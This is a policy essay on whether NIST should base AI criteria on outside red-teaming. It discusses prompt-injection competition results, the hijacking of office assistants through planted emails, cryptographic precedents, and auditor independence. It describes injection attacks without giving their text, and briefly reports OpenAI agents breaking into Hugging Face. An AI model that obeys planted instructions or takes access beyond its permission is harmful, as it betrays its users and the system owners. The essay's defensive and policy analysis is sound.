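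Some attacks succeeded against every model. The attack success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent, and highest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent. These rates count every attempt, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging. A buyer who saw only the 0.5 percent rate might not expect that attackers found at least one working attack against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios.

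The Arena also provides a partial check on CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. Attacks on DeepSeek V3.1, which CAISI had tested in 2025, succeeded in every scenario it faced, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models had notably low attack success rates. The organisers had asked developers to switch off extra filters, which made the comparison more even. These results support the direction of CAISI's finding but not the factor of 12, which concerned a different DeepSeek model. However, the most vulnerable model in the Arena was American, and the four American models CAISI tested all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's conclusion is therefore better supported for those two companies than for American models in general.

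### How the attacks transferred

After the competition, the organisers reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to test whether an attack that beats one model also beats the rest. This depended mainly on how robust the original target was. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

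The organisers also found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. They concluded that the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions, and that developers need to limit what agents can do as well as train the models better. This finding justifies a warning to the whole industry because the hazard is not confined to one developer's product.

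Anyone building a standard test from competition entries has to consider how well attacks transfer between models. Weak models yield many more successful attacks than strong ones, so a large sample consists mostly of attacks that strong models already resist. In the organisers' selection, 344 attacks came from attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. A standards body that used this selection unchanged would get a long test that does little to distinguish the best models. It could give more weight to the attacks that beat strong models, but there are few of them.

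Many attacks that succeeded during the competition failed when the organisers ran them again on the same models. The organisers had tested each attack only once per model because repeating hundreds of thousands of attempts was impractical, and they list this as a limitation.

Dziemian and colleagues report other limits. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which few real attackers would. They could not build up an attack over several turns. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. The organisers therefore warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use, and describe them as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack. That description seems too strong, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and an expert with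 the same information could do better than the average.

### Who received the attacks

The organisers released different parts of their data to different groups. Anyone can download the test environment, but the only public attacks are 95 that succeeded against a Qwen model and failed against every closed model the organisers tried. Each participating AI developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones. UK AISI and CAISI were to receive everything. Other researchers can ask the organisers to run the full benchmark for them.

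The arrangement keeps the most dangerous attacks away from criminals, but it also makes the public part a poor test of the major commercial products, because attacks that fail against those products are safer to publish. A vendor whose closed model was in the Arena could run the 95 public attacks and report a nearly perfect score. Outsiders who want to check the main results have to rely on the organisers or the two government institutes.

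The paper, whose authors include staff from CAISI and several developers, credits both institutes with feedback on the scoring, the scenarios and the text. CAISI says in its own account, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that it contributed to the methods of analysis. It plans to use the data, including the participants' attack strategies, to advise on the design of future competitions and to improve its own security measurements.

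CAISI has so far used the Arena to tell the public that every tested model had been hijacked. Its plans for the data would also make the Arena a source of methods and material. CAISI has not adopted any of the hijacking rates as a limit, but it suggests that such comparisons can help users judge the risks of different models. The ranking supports that suggestion better than the exact percentages do, because it stayed largely stable throughout the competition.

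CAISI's post repeats the approximate number of attempts and participants but does not mention that the attackers could see the whole conversation or that the organisers tested each attack only once. A link to the paper may be enough for a blog post, but if a criterion relied on the same results, NIST's information quality guidelines would require CAISI to state those limits.

### Measurements and guidance, but no criterion

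None of this work has yet produced a criterion. The 2025 hijacking study advised evaluators to keep improving shared test suites, adapt attacks to the system, look at each task separately, and try attacks more than once. Developers can follow this advice, but it doesn't set a maximum hijacking rate for agents.

The DeepSeek evaluation came closer to a government decision, because people used it to argue for banning DeepSeek's models from government devices. But a ban on a named developer's models doesn't set a criterion, because it gives developers no level of resistance to meet.

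CAISI has also asked companies how they improve and measure the security of AI agents. MeriTalk reports that CAISI wants to use the answers in guidelines and evaluation methods it is still developing. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration could bring such methods into federal purchasing, but NIST describes the agreement as support for evaluation and does not announce a passing score for hijacking tests.

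## The argument for relying on outside red teams

People who want NIST to base criteria on outside red-teaming can argue from four premises:

1. A criterion that ignores known attacks will pass unsafe systems.
2. The government cannot find enough of those attacks alone.
3. Outside teams find failures that developers and officials miss.
4. Other people can check the findings that outside teams publish.

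If all four premises are true, federal criteria should draw on outside red-teaming, though the argument doesn't establish how heavily. A premise may be strong enough to justify a warning but not a pass mark.

### Criteria that leave out known attacks

Suppose a criterion for office assistants tested only the requests that users type. The assistant in the Blue Elephant test could pass by refusing every harmful request, then forward a confidential file the next day because a stranger's email contained instructions to do so. Researchers had publicly described that weakness before the officials wrote their criterion. Testing with weak attacks can mislead almost as badly. In the 2025 hijacking study, the strongest published attack against one agent succeeded 11 percent of the time, while a new attack against the same agent succeeded 81 percent of the time.

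A developer could reply that a criterion requiring resistance to every known attack would fail all 13 models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, since participants hijacked every one of them. A purchasing agency has no use for a test that no model passes. Resistance can also make an assistant less useful. If an assistant ignored everything in its user's mail to avoid planted instructions, it couldn't use that mail to keep a calendar.

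Officials can take an attack into account without demanding that it never succeed. They could require an AI assistant to ask the user before it sends a file outside the company, or tolerate a higher success rate for attacks on calendar entries than for attacks on bank transfers. They can make these choices only if they know about the attack.

Officials would still have to consider attacks if they wrote requirements about design. The practices of October 2026 advise giving an agent only the access its task needs, and there is good reason to require this, since it offers some protection even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But an assistant that manages mail has to read messages from strangers and be able to mark messages as read, and in one of the Arena's scenarios that access was enough for an attack to hide a contract deadline from the user.

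### What a small centre can find

NIST's testing centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller gap because it also counts half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. This gives CAISI about $15 million this year and UK AISI almost six times as much. UK AISI also has more than three times the staff. Both comparisons put the British budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million.

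The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

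In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. The administration finished the order's testing framework in August, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

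The June instruction concerned reports on particular models, and NIST has continued to issue guidance, including its ten practices for AI agents, which came out four months later. In July it also launched a public programme that grades AI models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), so it will not fill the gap in public results on hijacking. NIST can therefore still write criteria, but readers cannot compare them with the centre's latest findings.

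The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed on 12 October. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to a senior official in his department. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

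In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could change or soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Neither news report describes the White House changing a finding. The reporting line probably has little effect on how many attacks the staff can discover. But if a criterion rested only on their unpublished tests, the public would have to trust results that nobody outside the government could check.

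The government, however, has much better access to models than most outside teams. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it announced in August 2024 and has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

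Developers often give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then see what the model itself can do, whereas a university testing the public version may mostly be measuring the company's filters. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where staff can presumably use secret knowledge about weapons or networks. Experts from other agencies can take part too. White House officials later had the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to Hindustan Times, but two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer that the testing continued.

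The US government has some say over who else gets early access to AI models. In September, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test their newest models before UK AISI did. Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. If an allied government has to wait, university teams can seldom expect access to more than the commercial version.

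The claim that the government needs outsiders largely fails for dangerous capabilities, because a team without secret knowledge or an unfiltered model is badly placed to judge whether that model could help someone build a weapon. But an outside team can test for hijacking under realistic conditions by using the version on sale, with its filters on, since criminals attack that version too.

The centre's size may also limit what it finds. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of its tests on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence, since CAISI could have reported weaknesses that the companies did not publish. It also doesn't support using outside red teams in particular, because UK AISI is a government body. A sceptic could conclude that Congress should simply pay for more testers.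 A draft bill would authorise $100 million for the centre, and a narrower one would raise its funding to $20 million.

More money would help, but the British example suggests it would not end the need for outsiders. UK AISI has several times the American centre's budget and still advised the Arena's organisers and arranged to receive their data. The Arena drew 464 participants and awarded $40,000 in prizes, or 0.4 percent of the American centre's yearly allocation. The prize money does not include the cost of building the scenarios and running the models, and the 50 most active participants did most of the attacking. Even so, no agency could hire 50 capable attackers for three weeks for $40,000.

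The centre also depends on other people's tests to measure ability. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models using nine widely used public benchmarks and one internal test, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

### What outsiders found in NIST's ciphers

For decades, NIST has invited outsiders to attack its proposed standards in cryptography, though not in AI. In 1997 it asked cryptographers worldwide to propose a new cipher for the federal government. It published the 15 designs it accepted as candidates and asked everyone, including rival designers, to look for weaknesses. In 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects much of the world's internet traffic.

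NIST began a similar process in 2016 for cryptographic methods that could withstand a future quantum computer. By early 2022 Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message. That February Ward Beullens of IBM Research in Zurich published an attack that worked out the secret key of Rainbow's smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. NIST left Rainbow out of its selection in July.

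SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, lasted a few months longer. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it in the process for another round of study. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers, some of whom worked at Microsoft, accepted that it was insecure. They had missed the weakness for years, and NIST had presumably missed it too, or it would not have kept SIKE in the process.

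These cases are memorable because the attacks worked. Nobody counts the analysts who spent months on a cipher and found nothing, or the flaws that designers fixed before anyone else saw their work. The missing count is a bigger problem with AI because developers red-team their own models and can keep much of what they find to themselves. When an outside team announces a new attack, the company may already have known about it.

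If so, the outsiders deserve less credit for discovery, but their finding is just as useful to NIST, which cannot write a criterion about a weakness that a developer knows about and keeps quiet. The Arena also provides direct evidence that failures remain after developers' own testing, since participants hijacked every model, including ones that companies were already selling. The participants knew more about the conversations than real attackers would, so the result does not show how often real attackers would find these failures.

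### Checking a published attack

Beullens had a possible conflict of interest, because other IBM researchers had helped to design three of the four methods that NIST selected that July, two of which were direct rivals of Rainbow. This hardly mattered, because he published his code and anyone with a laptop could run the attack over a weekend. Other cryptographers rewrote the attack on SIKE in free software within days and made it faster. When a finding is this easy to check, a standards body has less need to ask who paid for it. Outside AI red teams also have conflicts of interest, but few of their findings are as easy to confirm.

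Outside researchers can also publish a correct finding that has no effect for years. In 2006 NIST recommended four random number generators, which supply the unpredictable numbers that computers use to make secret keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came with two fixed constants, and NIST did not explain how they were chosen. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and a small sample of the generator's output, an eavesdropper could predict the rest.

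The two researchers could not prove that anyone held such a number, and they did not accuse the NSA, which had promoted the generator. But any cryptographer could check their mathematics. NIST still kept the generator in its guidance. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. It removed the generator from a draft in April 2014 and completed the withdrawal in 2015.

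NIST needed to rely on the 2007 finding only as notice. It did not have to decide whether the NSA had done anything wrong, because the same document offered three other generators and NIST could have dropped the suspect one with little disruption. The warning was public, but someone inside NIST still had to act on it. In 2014 NIST's outside advisory committee urged it to strengthen its own cryptographic staff so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary. A centre with no permanent director and a small budget may have the same difficulty judging and acting on red-teaming findings, whether they come from a university or another agency.

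Outsiders can only partly check many published findings about AI. The Arena's main results, for instance, rest largely on attacks that the public cannot see. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods might one day let outsiders confirm a result without seeing the attacks.

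Even a partly open finding is easier to examine than the government's own recent work, because the centre's newest assessments and the August testing framework are unpublished. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised this concern early. In a letter of 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research as far as possible, arguing that open findings help later researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two agencies to work together, so one can favour open publication without opposing classified testing.

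### How AI models differ from ciphers

Cryptographers assume that an enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key. Designers therefore publish the whole method, and anyone can attack it without asking permission. Most of the leading AI models, by contrast, are closed. An outside team usually reaches them through the developer's online service, cannot see how they work inside, and could lose access if the developer closed the team's account.

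A cipher also stays the same, so an analysis of AES from 2001, the year NIST standardised it, still applies. NIST took almost five years to standardise AES after its first announcement, and nearly eight to produce the first quantum-resistant standards. Few AI models stay on sale that long, and a developer may change a model several times while it is on sale. If NIST gave outsiders as long to attack a particular model, customers would probably have moved on to its successors before the results came in.

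The designers of a cipher state mathematically what an attacker must not be able to do and roughly how much computing an attack should require. Whether Beullens recovered the key is therefore a yes-or-no question. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a safe assistant, and a red team's result is a success rate that depends on who was attacking.

NIST was also able to reject Rainbow because other signature methods had survived. Attackers beat every model in the Arena, so a competition among AI models would leave NIST to choose between systems that had already failed and to decide how much failure to accept. The cryptographic competitions offer little guidance on that decision.

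Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closer to ciphers. A researcher can keep an exact copy of a DeepSeek model and repeat an attack on it years later, even if the company has stopped offering it. Other teams with the attacks and settings can therefore check a finding about such a model much as they checked the attack on Rainbow. However, the finding may not apply to the company's filtered online service.

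The precedent fits the tests better than it fits most of the models. AgentDojo is public, each version stays fixed, and it has written rules for what counts as a success. Outsiders can search it for flaws, as cryptographers did with Rainbow. Government staff did so in 2025, when they repaired its scenarios and found that its attacks were too weak. NIST could invite people to break a proposed test before recommending it, for example by building an assistant that passes but is still easy to hijack. A test that survived this would be sounder to recommend, although each new model would still need to be tested separately.

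## What makes a red team independent

Most AI red-teaming findings are harder to check than the attack on Rainbow, so readers often have to judge them partly by who could influence the team.

A developer can influence a red team by paying for the work, controlling access to the system, choosing what the team tests, or deciding what it may publish. A team can be free of some of these influences but not others. Suppose the university in the calendar test pays its own staff and writes its own ten emails, but the developer lends it the assistant on condition that the developer approves the paper. The developer then controls neither the funding nor the choice of tests, but the public may never learn of the 12 percent result because the developer can block the paper.

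A red team can take no payment from a developer and still depend on it for access. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It took no payment from OpenAI for this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But OpenAI controlled how long the investigators could work on its premises. They had two days at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

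Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, but in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) it promises the firm's embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's.

People can also disagree about whether a team's funding is independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

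### Four cases

A university group that tests an assistant through an ordinary subscription usually controls its own tests and paper. Public grants may cover its costs, though some academics also accept grants or free computing credits from developers. However, the group depends on the developer for access. In 2024 the terms of use of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers often forbade research into their models' weaknesses, according to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*, an Italian report on an open letter from researchers. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem because nobody can cut off its access.

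A hobbyist has the same freedoms but less protection. He funds his own work, attacks what he likes and posts what he finds. But the developer can close his account, and 01net reports that researchers had no formal way to contest a suspension. If he also needs the account for his job, he may avoid the attacks most likely to get him banned, and his results could understate the weakness even though nobody had paid or instructed him. Where the developer's terms forbid the test, he also lacks the permission that separates red-teaming from an ordinary attack. NIST could still use his finding as notice of a weakness once its own staff had confirmed it.

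Evaluators who work under contract can see much more, but on the developer's terms. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Six people from Apollo are to work inside OpenAI for four months and assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

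Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

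OpenAI keeps tighter control over access, choosing which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Apollo has a fairly strong right to publish its conclusions, but OpenAI has a lot of influence over the evidence behind them.

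The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is harder to classify. Its host, Gray Swan, sells AI security services, and evaluators have used its automated attack tool on frontier models. UK AISI and frontier developers sponsored the contest. Dziemian and colleagues disclose that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios. All four companies also had models in the ranking. Of the paper's 31 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and five for the American and British government institutes. Zico Kolter, one of the senior authors, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024.

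The organisers also hid the models' names and gave each participant a different random set of labels, so someone who wanted to embarrass a particular company couldn't easily pick out its model. The model shown by default was effectively random. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers.

Hiding the names protects the ranking from the participants' preferences but not from the developers' influence over the scenarios. A developer that helps design a contest could steer it towards attacks that its own model resists, though this is only a possibility. The finding that every model was vulnerable is unlikely to reflect bias towards the sponsors, since it was bad news for all of them. The order of the ranking deserves more caution, because some of the ranked companies helped design the contest and others, such as Google, are not among the collaborators named in the paper.

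### Whether dependence biases findings

The argument against dependent red teams starts from the developer's preference for favourable reports, at least in public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that public reports of safety incidents can provoke a media backlash, which gives developers a reason to obscure them. In private this preference is weaker and may even reverse, because a flaw is usually cheaper to fix if the red team finds it before release. A developer's payment to a red team is therefore a bigger concern when the report is for regulators or customers than when it is for the company's own engineers.

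A developer can put pressure on a red team only if the team has something to lose, and there is some direct evidence of this in AI. Developers take part in outside testing voluntarily and usually negotiate each contract separately, and evaluators need their cooperation to get access to the next model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. METR's example suggests that refusing payment removes only part of this pressure, because a team that charges nothing can still lose its access.

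The pressure may also affect the people evaluators interview. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed his account, but if employees believe it, evaluators will learn less from them.

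It is much less clear that these pressures change what AI red teams report. No well-known study has tested this directly by giving the same model to equally skilled red teams, some dependent on the developer and some not, and comparing their reports. Published reports can't answer the question either, because outsiders don't know how many unfavourable findings stayed private.

Most of the evidence on whether a developer's influence biases its red team comes from other fields. Brundage and colleagues warn of the "rubber stamping" that they say took hold in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competed for contracts from the firms they were to judge. In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable efficacy results about 27 percent more often than other studies. The sponsors may have tested more promising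 drugs or compared them with weak alternatives, without falsifying any data. Similarly, a developer could get a flattering result by choosing its red team's tests.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is better evidence of cause and effect. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

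The Gujarat experiment is only a partial guide to AI, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, but an attack success rate depends on the attacker. A lack of independence is therefore probably a bigger problem for red-teaming. An auditor in Gujarat had to misreport a reading to please a client, but a red team can get a low rate without misreporting anything, by using weak attacks or stopping early. In the 2025 hijacking study, a team that had stopped at the published attacks would have accurately reported a low rate for a vulnerable agent.

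Red teams can also have reasons to exaggerate. An alarming result may win customers for a security company or help a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk raise money. But outsiders can ask a team to demonstrate an attack it says works, and they have no similar check on a team that found nothing. Independence therefore matters most when a finding is reassuring, as when a vendor offers a red team's report as proof that its assistant meets a limit.

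### The cost of refusing all ties

A red team that accepted nothing from developers could avoid most of these conflicts, but the usual objection is that it would also lose the access that makes some tests informative. Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluators need a version of a model without safeguards to estimate the upper limit of its risks, and that public information seldom reveals whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. Part of Apollo's task is to check what OpenAI's training rewarded, which nobody could do with an ordinary subscription.

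The reply is convincing for criteria about dangerous capabilities and claims about training. It is weaker for a criterion about hijacking an AI office assistant, because a university can test that on the version sold to the public.

When a test needs private access, only the developer can grant it, but someone else can pay the red team, and the team can choose its own tests. The developer can reasonably ask to check the report for trade secrets and for attacks that criminals could copy, but this is a much narrower power than approving the conclusions.

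Evaluators can also accept ties to a developer without getting full access in return. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." When the company announced its four assessors in November, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

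### Comparing the remedies

Brundage and colleagues propose detailed rules for auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body act as an intermediary between developers and the firms that assess them. Researchers have separately asked for protection from lawsuits and account bans. In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised to work with outside auditors.

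| Remedy | Funding | Access | Choice of tests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor rules of Brundage and colleagues | Limits on shareholdings and on income from one client | Standard terms | Auditor sets methods and can adjust scope | Auditor vouches for the public summary |
| Clearinghouse of the Federation of American Scientists | Industry fee, paid through a neutral body | Only if accreditation standards cover it | Neutral body picks the auditor; standards could cover the tests | Only if accreditation standards cover it |
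| Researcher protections | None | Protects existing accounts | Permits good-faith tests that terms of use forbid | Reduces the threat of lawsuits |
| White House accord | None | None specified | None specified | None specified |

The rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* are most specific about money. A lead auditor could hold no direct shares in the developer, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. An audit firm would avoid depending on one client for a material part of its income. Other fields often set that limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, but *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers.

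The paper proposes a mandatory cooling-off period for people who move between a developer and an auditor. A long one could exclude many of the few people with the right skills, so the proposal would let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit.

An auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The paper argues that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring the next contract. It suggests that insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy or large customers could pay instead of the company being audited. Insurers have a reason to want accurate reports, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But the paper finds little evidence on how well these arrangements work and doesn't recommend one.

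It wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026. In September, Anthropic chose to pay Accenture with its own money, but said that pooled or government funds should eventually take over. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund, open only to assessors who meet criteria such as a record in red-teaming.

The paper proposes standard contract terms to protect the other kinds of independence. Auditors would choose their own methods and could adjust the scope as problems emerged. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft but not negotiate the conclusions. The auditor would count it against the developer if it refused access without a good reason. The developer could publish a summary of the report, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions.

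Somebody would have to enforce such terms, and the paper proposes an organisation like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. At present, developers can negotiate different terms with each evaluator, as Mother Jones reports OpenAI did with its four.

People who might benefit from these rules helped to write them. The paper has many authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess OpenAI's models. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits and has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. These ties give Congress a reason to consult people outside the field before it adopts the proposed limits, though they don't make the limits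 too strict or too lenient.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal focuses on the relationship between the developer and its auditor. Developers who opt in would pay a fee to fund a pool of accredited auditors. The clearinghouse would assign the auditors, so a developer could not reward a lenient firm with repeat business. The Gujarat experiment gives this proposal the best empirical support of the four, because it also combined central payment with neutral assignment. But the experiment added repeat measurements, so it can't show how well the other two changes would work without them.

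The fee is voluntary, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could perhaps leave the scheme. If only a few large companies paid, the scheme might depend on keeping them satisfied. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and according to the proposal itself, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. The clearinghouse could therefore replace some of the developers' influence with political influence, a concern NIST's testing centre already faces.

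Several lawmakers prefer licensing. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced a bill that provides for independent verification organisations. Fathom, the non-profit that helped to draft the bill, promotes a version in which the government would license these groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. CNBC reports that California has passed a law on such organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors. A licensed auditor risks losing its licence if it approves bad work. But developers who can choose among licensed firms can still favour the most lenient. Neutral assignment would prevent this.

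None of these arrangements would help hobbyists much. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. This would protect good-faith research legally and technically, so that researchers need not fear lawsuits or account bans. It would also give hobbyists the permission their tests may lack.

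Brundage and colleagues support legal protection for researchers who follow disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive data. They warn against making this protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when an audited system causes harm. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has similarly suggested that auditors may need to face liability and researchers may need protection from it. A safe harbour of this kind costs the government little and would give NIST more findings from people whom developers neither hired nor chose, but it would not let those people examine unreleased models.

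The White House accord is the vaguest of the four remedies. Its signatories promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether their safety controls work as intended. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the auditor's reports, which should make it harder for managers to hide a bad one, but the committee is still part of the company.

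The accord also doesn't define "independent." As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, it doesn't state who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai heads Schellman, which sells AI audits and could gain from stricter qualifications, but she describes the accord accurately. Another industry commentator argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

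More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, offered a minimum definition of independence in a public letter eleven days before the accord. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Accenture might not meet the second condition, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's business clients. The three conditions cover ownership and money, so an evaluator could meet all of them and still have no say over which employees it interviews.

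OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors fulfil its commitments under the accord, according to thezvi. Apollo's right to publish unfavourable conclusions comes from its own agreement with OpenAI, and another signatory could hire an auditor without granting that right. A purchasing agency that received a clean audit under the accord would therefore need to check the auditor's contract for that right before treating the audit as an independent judgment.

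## What red-teaming results can and cannot prove

Red-teaming shows only how a system responded to the attacks tried, even when no developer can influence the red team. If one planted email puts the Blue Elephant entry in the calendar, the assistant has the weakness, and later failed attacks cannot disprove it. If fifty emails fail, the assistant may be secure, or it may still be vulnerable to an email the team did not try.

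A successful attack proves a vulnerability only under the test's threat model, and only if the judge was right to count it as a success. The attack does not have to work every time, because an attacker can try again, for instance by resending an email. When the Arena's organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, according to Dziemian and colleagues.

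In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise much of the published work on attack success rates. They exempt red-teaming used as an "existence proof", because showing only that a failure is possible does not require measurement.

### Three hundred failures in a row

Failed attacks provide some evidence about how often attacks succeed. Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The team can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent.

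As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the success rate is 3 divided by the number of failed attempts. A limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million, eleven times as many attempts as the Arena collected. Rates this low matter for a popular product. If attackers send a million hostile emails a year to an assistant's users, a success rate of one in a thousand means a thousand successful attacks.

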